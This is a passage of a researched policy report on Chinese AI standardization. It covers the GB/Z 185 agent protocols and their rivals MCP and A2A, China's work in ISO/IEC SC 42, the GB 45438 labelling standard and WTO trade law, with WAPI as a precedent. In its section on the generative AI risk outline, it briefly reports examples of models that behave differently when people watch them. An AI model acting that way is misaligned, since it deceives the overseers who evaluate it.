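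On 26 June 2026 SAC announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of guidance documents on agent interconnection that introduces a Chinese protocol, Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) counts seven documents, covering general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counts eight but names the same seven subjects.

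CESI led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University, the software company Inspur and others. Ma reports more than 30 participating organisations, while Forkast reports more than 70 companies. A pilot programme with 27 organisations began in December 2025, before SAC published the series.

#### The rival protocols

Two protocols from American companies already do much of this. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. IETF's *CDI-Agent* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across organisations, defines MCP as a standard way to invoke tools and exchange data with external hosts. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents describe themselves and exchange tasks.

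Google and Anthropic both gave up control of their protocols. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund under the same foundation that December. The IEEE played a similar role for Wi-Fi, as a body outside ISO and IEC where competing companies could develop a common technology.

| Function | GB/Z 185 | Work elsewhere |
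|---|---|---|
| Identity | Codes and identity management | Several proposals |
| Description and discovery | One document on each | A2A; proposals to the IETF |
| Interaction between agents | One document | A2A |
| Use of tools | One document | MCP |

Agent standards could also be developed at the IETF. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft there, but a draft has no official standing unless the IETF takes it up. Chinese researchers have proposed protocols there. *AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol* (Cui, Chao and Du, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, proposes a common format for describing agents and a way to find them by capability. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) proposes a gateway that matches a request to a suitable agent.

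Some Chinese companies also use the American protocols. In April, W3C (2026) published slides from the payment company Alipay that show A2A carrying messages between Alipay's systems and service providers' agents. A Chinese company could support AIP at home and A2A abroad, much as Apple and Dell put both WAPI and Wi-Fi in their phones for China.

According to SESEC, China led five projects in SC 42 in December 2025, none of them about agents. SAC announced GB/Z 185 six months later, so those projects are a poor guide to what China may propose now.

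#### Whether WAPI's objections would apply

Secrecy should be less of a problem. 0dev's unsigned post *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability* reports that AIP version 2.1 is open source. If that is correct, foreign engineers can examine the protocol before a vote and write their own software for it, neither of which they could do with SMS4 in 2005.

The identity codes could still make trust an issue, because someone has to issue them, check the applicants and cancel a code after misuse. A second unsigned post, 0dev's *China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, says important agents in China have already received more than 2,000 codes. Other governments would want to know whether they could run their own registries or whether their companies would depend on a Chinese one. WAPI's authentication server raised a similar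 question on a smaller scale, although each network could have its own server.

The complaint about closed development would partly apply. The drafters Ma names are all Chinese. The mirror committee does not exclude all foreign companies, since Siemens helped write two parts of China's standard on large models. But a foreign company's seat in a Chinese working group is a weak substitute for other countries having a say in the text. If China proposed the series for committee development, foreign experts could rewrite it, which would largely answer the objection.

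Incompatibility is a concern, but it would do less damage for agents than it did for Wi-Fi. Many WEP devices could not run a new security method because their hardware was too limited. Agents are software, so a developer can add a second protocol with an update or use a gateway to translate between the two. But a gateway may lose information that only one protocol can express, and it adds another system that attackers can target.

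Duplication would be the most damaging objection to the parts on interaction and tool use, because A2A and MCP already cover both. If neither American protocol had become an International Standard when China made its proposal, there would be no formal conflict, but national bodies could still ask why they need a second protocol. The Linux Foundation could also seek ISO/IEC recognition for A2A and MCP first. ISO and IEC published SPDX, the foundation's format for listing software components, as an International Standard in 2021.

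China has a better case on agent identity. Zhu Meina, an official at SAC, said in June that there was no international consensus on how to manage it, and the competing proposals support her claim. Other countries would give up much less by adopting a standard that fills this gap than by adopting one that replaces A2A. But an identity standard might run into the same dispute over committee boundaries as WAPI's certificates did, because SC 27 already covers identity management.

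The identity codes' chances of recognition depend largely on whether they can work without the rest of AIP. The IETF's *MACP* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a system in which agents communicate through A2A and reach outside resources through MCP. A separate gateway handles discovery and trust, and each agent has a globally unique "Agent Identity Code", a term that also appears in the Chinese series. China could propose its codes as an option for such a system, much as SC 27 added SM4 to a list of ciphers. If the codes require AIP, foreign developers would have to adopt a second protocol to use them, and national bodies would have much the same reason to reject them as they had to reject WAPI.

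## What China has achieved by leading work inside SC 42

In AI, China has so far worked mainly by developing standards in committee. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more. This is a much better record than that of WAPI, which never reached publication. But there is no sign that any of the eleven began as a Chinese national standard, and China is writing separate domestic standards on some of the same subjects.

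### How SC 42 is organised

The United States has held the chair and the secretariat of SC 42 since JTC 1 set up the committee in 2017. China hosted the first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018.

In September 2025 the committee had 49 P-members, 26 O-members and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and had another 61 in progress.

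Five working groups do much of the drafting. Six more groups, which SC 42 shares with other committees, cover software testing, health care, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. The table shows who leads the five main groups and where the eleven Chinese-led documents belong:

| Group | Subject | Convenor in November 2024 | Convenor in December 2025 | Chinese-led documents |
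|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Canada | Ireland | 0 |
| WG 2 | Data | United States | China | 2 |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland | Ireland | 2 |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan | Japan | 0 |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China | China | 7 |

China has probably led WG 5 since the group began work in 2019. ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of former officers includes only one earlier convenor, Tangli Liu, who was also Chinese. The group's secretary is Chinese as well.

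An American, David Boyd, still convened WG 2 in November 2024, but a Chinese expert had taken over by December 2025. That July, China's mirror committee had said it wanted leading roles in data, trustworthiness and governance. It will have to wait for the other two, because the terms of the Irish convenors of WG 1 and WG 3 run through 2027, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

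### Chinese experts and projects

China had 106 registered experts in SC 42 in July 2025, about 13% of the committee's total, while the average P-member had around 16. SESEC reports that Chinese experts take part in all five working groups and all six joint working groups, so China can follow nearly everything the committee drafts, which many smaller countries cannot do.

SESEC lists these documents as Chinese-led:

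| Document | Subject | Type | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | | | |
| TR 24372:2021 | Overview of computational approaches | Technical report | WG 5 |
| TS 4213:2022 | Measuring how well models classify | Technical specification | WG 5 |
| TS 8200:2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | WG 3 |
| TR 17903:2024 | Overview of machine learning hardware | Technical report | WG 5 |
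| 5392:2024 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International Standard | WG 5 |
| 5259-4:2024 | Data quality process | International Standard | WG 2 |
| **In development, December 2025** | | | |
| 4213 | Performance measurement for four kinds of AI task | International Standard | WG 5 |
| 25623 | Framework for describing models | International Standard | WG 2 |
| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International Standard | WG 5 |
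| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | WG 3 |
| TS 42112 | Efficient model training | Technical specification | WG 5 |

Only two of the six published documents are International Standards in the full sense, though SESEC calls all six "international standards". ISO and IEC use a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when countries cannot yet agree on a full standard. A technical report only provides information, so it contains no requirements for companies to meet.

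The projects in development are more significant, since three of the five are meant to become full standards. One of these, 4213, extends the 2022 specification, which covers classification, to regression, clustering and recommendation. "Chinese-led" can overstate China's role, however. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) nominated two editors for 4213, Lingzhong Meng from China and Michael Thieme from the United States.

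#### China's share of the output

SC 42's annual plans make it possible to follow China's share over time. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the committee had published 32 documents by September 2024, 12 of them in the previous year. Four of those 12 were Chinese-led. None of the eight that followed in the next year was:

| | All SC 42 publications | Chinese-led | Share |
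|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| September 2024 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| September 2025 | 40 | 6 | 15% |

China's share of work in progress was lower, at five of 61 projects (8%). Both shares are still high for one of 49 P-members.

China's share in late 2026 is less certain. ISO links 58 SC 42 standards to the UN's development goals, so the committee has probably published well over 40 documents by now, unless the 58 include drafts. If the total is 58 and China still has six, its share has fallen to about 10%. If four of China's five projects have also been published since, its share is about 17%. The fifth, TS 25568, was still a committee draft in May 2026.

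China's position looks more ordinary by its number of project editors. In October 2024, SC 42 reappointed editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and South Korea had three. China had two, the same as the United States, Canada and India. The list leaves out editors of newly proposed projects, so it understates China's upcoming work.

AI is also a small part of China's work in ISO and IEC. *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) gives official figures of 285 Chinese-led standards published in 2025 and 1,183 in total. The six from SC 42 are about half a percent of that total.

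### The origins of two published documents

If China were using its posts to turn national standards into international ones, some of the Chinese-led documents should have begun as Chinese national standards. The data quality standard and the controllability specification are good ones to check because they have more practical content than the overviews.

ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes how an organisation can ensure the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate models, including how it labels the data. SC 42 agreed in April 2020 to ballot it together with two other parts in its series, and approved all three projects by October. The standard came out in July 2024. The series has six parts, of which Part 1 sets the terminology, and experts from Japan, South Korea and the United States edited other parts. A Chinese text would have needed a good deal of rewriting to fit this structure.

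Xiaoqi Cao from China edited ISO/IEC TS 8200, which sets out principles for keeping an automated AI system under control, for example by making its current state observable. SC 42 agreed to ballot the project in spring 2021 and published the specification three years later.

No earlier Chinese text has been found for either document, though the editors may have drawn on Chinese drafts or company documents. SC 42's working documents are behind a login, so outsiders cannot compare the first drafts with the published versions to see how much of the Chinese experts' wording survived. On this evidence, neither document can be counted as a Chinese national text recognised by ISO and IEC.

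The Chinese-led documents have still influenced later work. In April 2024 SC 42 changed the scope of its planned standard on human oversight of AI, which has a Japanese editor, to say that it "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200". At the same meeting the committee approved requests to label 13 documents as "horizontal", which means committees in many fields can build on them. Three of the 13 were Chinese-led: the data quality standard, the knowledge engineering standard and the report on hardware.

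### The guidance on generative AI risks

More is known about the early stages of TS 25568, because the proposal and a first outline are public. SAC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) names An Qing of Alibaba as project leader and proposes a technical specification instead of a full standard. It places the work in WG 3, under an Irish convenor.

SAC justified the project by pointing to gaps in existing international standards. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, did not cover the sources of risk specific to generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, had no controls specific to generative AI. No ISO standard identified who should deal with which risk. SAC reviewed 16 international documents in this way and explained how the proposed one would relate to each.

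With WAPI, China had attacked the existing standard. Here it accepted the existing standards and offered to fill in what they lacked.

#### What the outline contained

ISO's June 2024 outline, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, contains little that is recognisably Chinese. It cites only ISO and IEC documents. Many of its examples come from the international literature on AI safety, such as models that behave differently when people are watching them, or chatbots that make it easier to obtain knowledge about chemical and biological weapons.

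One possible exception is the requirement that generated content "align with mainstream social values". This resembles the language of Chinese internet regulation, although the outline also asks for content that reflects the various preferences in society. It is unclear whether the phrase is still in the current draft, since other countries had an obvious reason to question it.

The outline also argues that it is unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for malicious users, and that the companies providing a platform or service are better placed to manage them than the model itself. That would suit a company such as Alibaba, which releases models for others to run. It would probably also suit American companies that release open models, so the position reflects a commercial interest more than a national one.

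Much of the text was still missing. The chapters on the consequences and likelihood of each risk, and on treatment and controls, were only headings. These chapters would tell a company what to do, and experts from every participating country could help write them. China's early influence was mostly on the choice of subject, the structure and the list of risks.

#### Progress since 2024

The German standards body DIN lists 12 February 2025 as the project's start date. SAC had hoped to circulate a committee draft in August 2025 and publish in January 2027. The committee draft went out on 8 May 2026, according to the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian national body. That was more than eight months behind SAC's schedule, and publication in January 2027 now looks unlikely.

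### Separate standards for use in China

SESEC reports that China's planned national standard on generative AI risks will probably differ too much from TS 25568 to count even as a modified adoption. Other countries may have changed the international draft so much that it no longer fits China, or the Chinese experts may have written it for an international audience from the beginning. The 2024 outline supports the second explanation, because it already relied on ISO and IEC documents before formal drafting began. However, a planning group in WG 3 had handled the outline by then, so foreign experts may have influenced it early on.

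#### GB/T 46347 and its sources

The Chinese standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, shows how international guidance enters a national text. According to SESEC, it has three main sources:

- GB/T 24353, a Chinese standard on risk management in general, which is an identical adoption of ISO 31000.
- The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the Chinese cybersecurity committee.
- ISO/IEC 23894.

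Two of the three therefore originated as ISO or ISO/IEC texts. The Chinese standard takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894 and adds a scoring system with levels from "initial" to "optimization". It also has its own list of ethical risks, including deepfakes and "information cocoons", where people see only content that matches their existing views.

The scores make the standard more useful to regulators and large customers, who can ask for a certain level. CESI has announced trial assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry.

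China's planned maturity model for companies that use AI also turns international guidance into a grading system. The model grew out of an association standard that referred to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard.

#### Why China keeps the two apart

By July 2025, the international group of China's mirror committee had adopted two SC 42 standards, one on terminology and one on management systems, according to SESEC. Neither is on the list of Chinese-led documents, so China evidently decides which standards to adopt separately from which projects to lead.

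Part of the explanation is industrial policy. Yang Lei of CESI told the December 2025 meeting that China was moving from an "open-loop" AI industry, which depended on foreign chips, models and test methods, to a "closed-loop" one that supplies its own. National standards on testing and risk are part of that plan. The mirror committee also writes standards to support particular Chinese regulations, as it did with its series on large models. An international text would rarely match those regulations closely enough.

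Chinese companies have different needs abroad. At a meeting CESI held in April 2026, companies including Huawei and Alibaba discussed the trouble Chinese AI firms have adapting to foreign rules. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. An exporter benefits if international guidance covers its kind of product and assigns responsibility in a way it can accept, even if that guidance differs from China's rules.

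The arrangement gives China some influence over the international text without restricting its choices at home. It also weakens the case for recognizing Chinese national standards internationally. If SAC later proposed its own standard on generative AI risks to SC 42, other countries could ask why they needed it when a Chinese-led document already covered the subject.

### How much influence the posts give

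A convenor can shape the agenda most at the start of a project. SC 42 asks each working group for a plan every year, and usually acts on a group's recommendation when it ballots a new project. The convenor leads the discussions that produce these plans and recommendations.

WG 5 is the best evidence that leading work inside SC 42 matters. Every existing document and project in its 2024 plan was Chinese-led, as were three of the five projects its 2025 plan listed for the next 12 months. The only item for the next 36 months was a series, begun by a Chinese-led project, on adding knowledge to pretrained models. The longer-term ideas included a possible standard related to artificial general intelligence.

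But the causation could be reversed. China may have sought the leadership of WG 5 because its companies already had many experts in computing hardware and model performance. Chinese experts also succeeded without a Chinese convenor. The data quality standard came from WG 2, which had American convenors, and the controllability specification came from WG 3, which had an Irish one.

WG 5's subjects are also fairly specialised. The documents with the widest reach in management and regulation, such as the AI vocabulary, the management system standard and the guidance on impact assessment, come from WG 1, where China has led no work.

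#### Votes on new projects

Other countries can oppose a project whoever convenes the group. At its meeting in Versailles in October 2024, SC 42 decided whether to ballot six new proposals:

| Proposal | Nominated editor | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing models (25623) | China | 2 | 7 |
| Removing personal identifiers from training data | India | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability assessment | India | 3 | 3 |
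| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | 4 | 4 |

The United States and the United Kingdom objected to the Chinese proposal, but the votes on the other proposals make this look less like geopolitical rivalry. The United States also objected to all three Indian proposals, one of which drew twice as many objections as the Chinese one. The Chinese proposal did have the most abstentions, which may reflect political caution or a lack of interest. All six proposals went to a ballot, and the Chinese project had won approval by the end of 2025.

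Some Chinese projects met no resistance. When SC 42 decided in April 2024 to ballot the new version of 4213, which has Chinese and American editors, nobody objected or abstained. At that meeting, the United States objected to a Korean proposal from the same working group. Both decisions were about whether to hold a ballot, so the records are only a rough guide to how countries later voted.

#### Limits on the chair and the convenor

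Other countries can challenge a subcommittee's work even when China holds the chair. Yu Yuntao, a Chinese expert, chairs SC 43, the JTC 1 subcommittee for brain-computer interfaces. At the JTC 1 meeting China hosted in Chengdu in November 2025, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of SC 43's work, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. A special group within SC 43 is now to clarify that scope.

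Consensus drafting similarly limits a convenor, who can put a subject on the agenda and keep the work moving but needs the other experts to agree on the wording. China can tolerate this limit in general guidance, where it gains something as long as the document exists and covers the right topics. The limit is a bigger problem for a protocol such as China's agent interconnection series, where a change to a message format could make the international version incompatible with products already in use in China.

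## Compulsory standards and trade law

Most Chinese AI standards are voluntary, but China has made at least one compulsory and may do the same with others. China's agent protocol, GB/Z 185, is only guidance, so developers can ignore it. In 2003, by contrast, China ordered suppliers of wireless equipment to use WAPI.

### Compulsion and pressure

A standard is compulsory if the government bans products or services that do not comply with it. Ignoring a voluntary standard is legal but can still be expensive, for several reasons:

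- A regulation may depend on it. SESEC notes that the GB/T 45288 series on large models supports two sets of binding Chinese rules, one on deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar content) and one on generative AI. A provider might be able to prove compliance in some other way, but the official test is the safest.
- Buyers or certifiers may ask for it. If large customers started to demand a certain score under GB/T 46347, the voluntary standard on AI risk management, suppliers would need an assessment to win their business.
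- Public bodies may favour products that follow it. China did this for its own wireless technology in December 2005.

A government can also make a voluntary standard compulsory for some products by refusing to approve those without it, as the ministry did with WAPI for phones in 2009.

Governments often disagree about whether a standard is really voluntary. WTO (2023) lists a trade concern that Japan raised at the WTO, with support from the European Union and the Philippines, about a GB/T standard on the security of office devices. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) describes a similar complaint by the United States, which argued that a Chinese draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity would create requirements in practice, even though it did not formally come from the government. When China complained about a European cybersecurity standard, the EU replied that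 the standard was voluntary and that companies could do without the certificate.

### What the TBT Agreement requires

*From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) summarises the three-part test for technical regulations (compulsory product rules) that WTO judges developed in disputes over asbestos and sardines. A technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down characteristics of that product, and be mandatory.

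A government that adopts such a rule has four main duties:

1. It must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones (Article 2.1).
2. It must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim (Article 2.2).
3. It must use relevant international standards as a basis (Article 2.4).
4. It must notify other WTO members of the draft and allow them to comment (Article 2.9). This applies if the rule may significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or has none to follow.

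A separate annex sets similar obligations for voluntary standards, including equal treatment and the use of international standards. China therefore cannot avoid the agreement just by issuing a standard as voluntary (GB/T) rather than compulsory (GB). But only technical regulations can benefit from the "safe haven" in Article 2.5.

#### The exceptions

The exception for ineffective or inappropriate international standards mentions "fundamental technological problems" as one possible reason, but WTO judges had not interpreted that phrase when Azevedo (2024) wrote *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*.

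National security is one of the legitimate aims in Article 2.2, along with preventing deceptive practices and protecting health, safety and the environment. A security rule is therefore still subject to the agreement and must be no more restrictive than necessary. When India argued that its telecommunications rules were exempt because they concerned national security, the United States pointed out that the agreement lists security among the aims a technical regulation may pursue. But Lachmann finds that in practice national security has become an informal "quasi-exception", because governments rarely compromise on rules they consider vital to it.

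Government purchasing is a clearer exception. China once told the WTO's TBT committee that it had narrowed a set of proposed rules to public procurement, so they were no longer within the committee's remit.

### The legal case over the WAPI mandate

WAPI's 2003 mandate easily meets the test for a technical regulation because it applied to wireless network equipment, specified how that equipment had to protect a connection, and banned equipment that did not comply.

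The strongest objection concerned licensing. In February 2004 several American business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, met in Washington to plan their opposition. They argued that forcing foreign manufacturers to produce WAPI equipment with Chinese competitors violated national treatment, the WTO principle behind the first duty above. Gao counts eleven Chinese companies with access to the algorithm, while *Breaking Down Trade Barriers* (Updegrove 2004) gives 24. Neither list includes a foreign company, so the difference hardly affects the objection. Foreign manufacturers could not get access directly, which would have weakened any Chinese reply that many domestic manufacturers also lacked it.

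BWIPS, the group that drafted WAPI, defended the mandate by arguing that a country had a sovereign right to set the standard for its own market to protect its security. China could have argued under Article 2.4 that the international wireless standard was ineffective because WEP was weak. The article also covers standards close to completion, so the United States could have answered that 802.11i was almost finished.

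The defence was weaker on whether China needed such a restrictive rule. According to Updegrove, China could instead have helped to improve Wi-Fi security in the IEEE, proposed WAPI as an international standard first, or at least made the technology available to everyone. China's later decision to publish the cipher also suggests that secrecy had not been essential.

The claim that WAPI broke trade law is plausible, but no WTO panel ruled on it. The United States had filed its first WTO complaint against China in March 2004, over a tax on semiconductors, so the threat of a case over WAPI was credible. China suspended the mandate in April, before the United States brought a case. The strongest American argument was probably the one about licensing.

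The procurement order of December 2005 was legally safer. China maintained that it had made no WTO commitment on government purchasing. A Huawei executive told Gao that experience with Linux had also encouraged the policy, because China had already required government offices to use a domestic version.

### How a mandate affects a bid for ISO/IEC status

A country with a compulsory standard has a legal reason to want ISO and IEC to adopt it, because the country could then invoke Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to defend the mandate.

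In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a WTO panel held that a country invoking Article 2.5 must prove that its rule qualifies for this protection. The rule must also be "in accordance with" the international standard, which requires a closer match than using parts of it as a basis. China could lose the protection if it made a national version compulsory after adding substantial requirements of its own. Making all of GB/T 46347 compulsory would be hard to defend because the standard adds a scoring system.

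The legal advantage for China puts countries that export to it at a disadvantage. If China makes a technology compulsory, having voted for it as an international standard could weaken an exporting country's case in a trade dispute. National bodies that expect this have a reason to oppose a standard they would accept on technical grounds.

Voters in the first WAPI ballot had some reason to worry about this. China had suspended its mandate but not cancelled it, and the procurement order came out during the voting.

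There is little direct evidence that the mandate lost WAPI votes, since national bodies did not list it among their main reasons for opposing the standard. But two of those reasons, closed development and secrecy, were closely tied to how China had imposed WAPI at home, so the mandate may have done more damage indirectly than is apparent from the national bodies' comments.

### The compulsory standard on labelling AI content

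GB 45438-2025 is the clearest example of a compulsory AI standard in China. It specifies how to label AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. China issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. The standard accompanies a regulation, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which determines when a service has to add labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the regulation with several other ministries.

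#### What companies have to do

The standard applies to companies that generate content for the public and to platforms that distribute it. An "explicit" label is one that users can notice. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the requirements are quite specific:

| Content | Explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI generated", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
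| Image | Words at an edge or corner, with a height of at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code |
| Video | Words on the opening frame, lasting at least two seconds |

An "implicit" label is stored in the file's metadata, where software can read it. It records whether the content is definitely, possibly or suspected to be AI-generated, which service made it, which platform distributed it, and the number each of them gave it. Companies may add a digital watermark, but the standard does not require one.

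Platforms must check for labels and add warnings where appropriate, and app stores must check whether apps comply, according to SESEC. The CAC official Yu Yonghe explained in an article that the system was meant to make AI content identifiable and traceable, according to Geopolitechs's summary, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

#### Notification to the WTO

China followed a more orderly procedure than it had with WAPI. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard* dates the domestic consultation from 14 September to 13 November 2024. The Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024) shows that the WTO circulated China's notification on 17 October, with comments due by 16 December, which gave other governments 60 days to respond. China issued the final standard about ten weeks after that deadline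 and gave companies another six months to comply. In 2003, China had issued the order on WAPI only five days before it was due to take effect.

It is unclear whether any WTO member commented on the draft. Governments can send comments directly to the country concerned, so some may have objected even though there was no prominent dispute.

The legal objections to WAPI would be harder to make against GB 45438. Its metadata format is public, and a foreign company can write the required fields without a licence from a Chinese competitor. Labelling also fits the aim of preventing deceptive practices, although Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI generated content* (2024) said the draft regulation was meant to protect national security and public interests.

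A complaint about international standards would have a stronger basis. GB 45438 requires the use of only one other standard, GB 18030, which covers the encoding of Chinese characters. If a relevant international standard for labels existed, another country could ask why China had not used it.

### Standards that may become compulsory

In 2026 SAC ordered a compulsory standard on AI agent security, which would join GB 45438. The standard need not include the agent interconnection protocol. But if it required agents to carry the identity codes in GB/Z 185, for example, that part of the guidance would become compulsory even though the document kept its GB/Z prefix.

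A more direct change would be to turn the guidance on agents and device grading into compulsory standards, as experts suggested in December 2025. For the agent series, they said this would happen only after a pilot phase and "where warranted". According to SESEC, two CESI officials complained that without a common scale, companies competed on unregulated claims about intelligence and consumers could not tell which claims were accurate. This complaint supports a common label, and possibly a compulsory one.

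SAC has since published both series as guidance and has not announced a decision to make either compulsory. The pilot phase should provide some evidence of whether the protocol works outside the companies that wrote it. China mandated WAPI before usable products were on the market, and it has good reason not to repeat that mistake.

Risk management is moving more gradually. CESI's trial assessments under GB/T 46347 do not make that standard compulsory, although regulators might later rely on the results. The experts who wanted an early national standard on generative AI risks also hoped it would provide a first regulatory framework.

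Some binding Chinese AI rules are not standards. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes measures that were due to take effect in July 2026 for AI services that simulate human personalities. Rules like these can restrict foreign companies even if there is no standard for China to submit to ISO and IEC.

### Whether the TBT Agreement covers online AI services

The TBT Agreement covers goods, while GB 45438 regulates companies that provide online services. A chatbot opened in a browser may therefore fall under the WTO's services agreement, GATS. GATS requires a country to treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors it has agreed to open, and it gives international standards a much weaker role. ISO/IEC status would therefore give China less legal protection for a rule on online services than for a rule on phones.

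#### The case against coverage

Governments have previously used the boundary between goods and services to reject complaints. South Korea argued that its standard for a mobile internet platform was a technical interface standard that belonged under GATS. China said that complaints about data storage and transfers abroad under one of its regulations "went beyond the scope" of the TBT Agreement, and that it had notified the regulation only "to show good will". China could say the same about its notification of GB 45438.

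It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a product characteristic. Many AI rules govern how a company develops or supervises a system, and the effect may not be visible in the product the customer receives. In a case on seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics. A rule on how a company manages AI risks might fail that test even if the AI were built into a physical product.

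#### The case for coverage

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examined the EU's AI Act under both agreements. According to Azevedo, Soprana argued that the Act passes the three-part test because it applies to products that use AI, sets characteristics for those products according to their risk, and is compulsory. A WTO panel on palm oil found that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel, and Azevedo suggests that the same reasoning could apply to an AI system's level of risk.

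The agreement's definition of a technical regulation expressly includes marking and labelling requirements, which further supports treating labelling rules as technical regulations. But these requirements must concern a product, and the definition does not make clear whether a generated video or an online chatbot is one.

Recent practice also supports the view that the TBT Agreement covers AI. The EU notified its AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, and China described the product covered by GB 45438 as "artificial intelligence". Lachmann finds that governments facing complaints about digital products have recently stopped arguing that these products are not goods. The committee has also held sessions on AI and other intangible digital products.

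China would now find it awkward to deny that trade rules cover AI regulation, because in March 2022 it used the same committee to complain about the EU's draft AI Act. China called the draft's definition of an AI system too broad and objected to giving authorities access to source code. It later criticised the penalties and the procedures for checking compliance. The EU defended its rules and, in Lachmann's account, did not dispute that the committee could discuss them.

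None of this would bind a WTO panel. A government may notify a rule as a precaution or discuss it out of courtesy, and the palm oil case concerned a physical fuel. The agreement probably covers AI built into a device, but it is unsettled whether it applies to a purely online service.

### Where a dispute like WAPI's could arise

The likelihood of a similar dispute depends on what China makes compulsory:

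| Possible Chinese measure | Under the TBT Agreement? | Similarity to WAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Phones must support the Chinese agent protocol | Very probably | High: foreign devices would need a second, Chinese technology |
| Phones, televisions or earphones must carry an intelligence grade | Very probably | Moderate: extra tests, but no effect on compatibility |
| Online agents must have Chinese identity codes | Disputed | Moderate to high, depending on who can issue codes |
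| Online services must label AI content | Disputed | Low: the format is public |
| Public bodies must prefer Chinese agents | Probably not | High, but only to the 2005 procurement order |
| Companies may seek a voluntary risk assessment | Only the weaker duties for voluntary standards, if it covers a product | Low, unless the assessment becomes a condition of sale |

A compulsory protocol in phones would be the closest parallel to WAPI. It would apply to physical products, compete with protocols that foreign companies already use, and resemble the rule that put WAPI into iPhones. An open licence would remove the worst feature of the original WAPI mandate, but foreign manufacturers would still have to build and test products separately for China.

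Humanoid robots could become another source of disputes. The mirror committee has discussed a standard that would give each robot a unique identification code, and its experts considered such standards necessary for safety and traceability. If China made the codes compulsory, foreign manufacturers would want to know who assigned them and what information companies had to hand over.

Trade law would probably work more slowly than it did in 2004, when China suspended the WAPI mandate less than five months after ordering it. According to Lachmann, WTO members raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025 without resolving them. By then, no digital trade complaint in the WTO's committees had become a formal dispute. Even a country that won before a panel might not get a final ruling, because the loser can appeal to an Appellate Body that no longer functions.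 China could therefore keep a compulsory AI standard in force for years while national bodies decided whether to accept it in ISO and IEC.

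## Votes, alliances and rival forums

China has to win support for an AI standard country by country in ISO and IEC, so it needs companies and experts inside those countries to argue for the standard. WAPI had few such allies in 2006. By 2010 it had enough to win a ballot on a new project, though perhaps not enough to keep the project going.

### How a country decides its vote

A national body normally consults a committee of people who work in the field before it votes. Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists engineers, researchers, academics and sometimes public officials among those who propose standards and argue over the details. Many of them work for companies with an interest in the result.

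A company has no vote of its own, but one with offices in several countries, such as Intel, Cisco or Huawei, can have employees on several national committees and make the same case to each.

The IEEE had no vote on WAPI either, so it wrote to the countries that did. Its case came from a small group. Minutes of the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2005) list 16 people at a November 2005 session on the comments against WAPI. Jesse Walker of Intel chaired the session, and his colleague Kapil Sood took the minutes. In January 2006, when the ballot was already open, the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2006) recorded a vote of 10 to 0 for a summary of its position.

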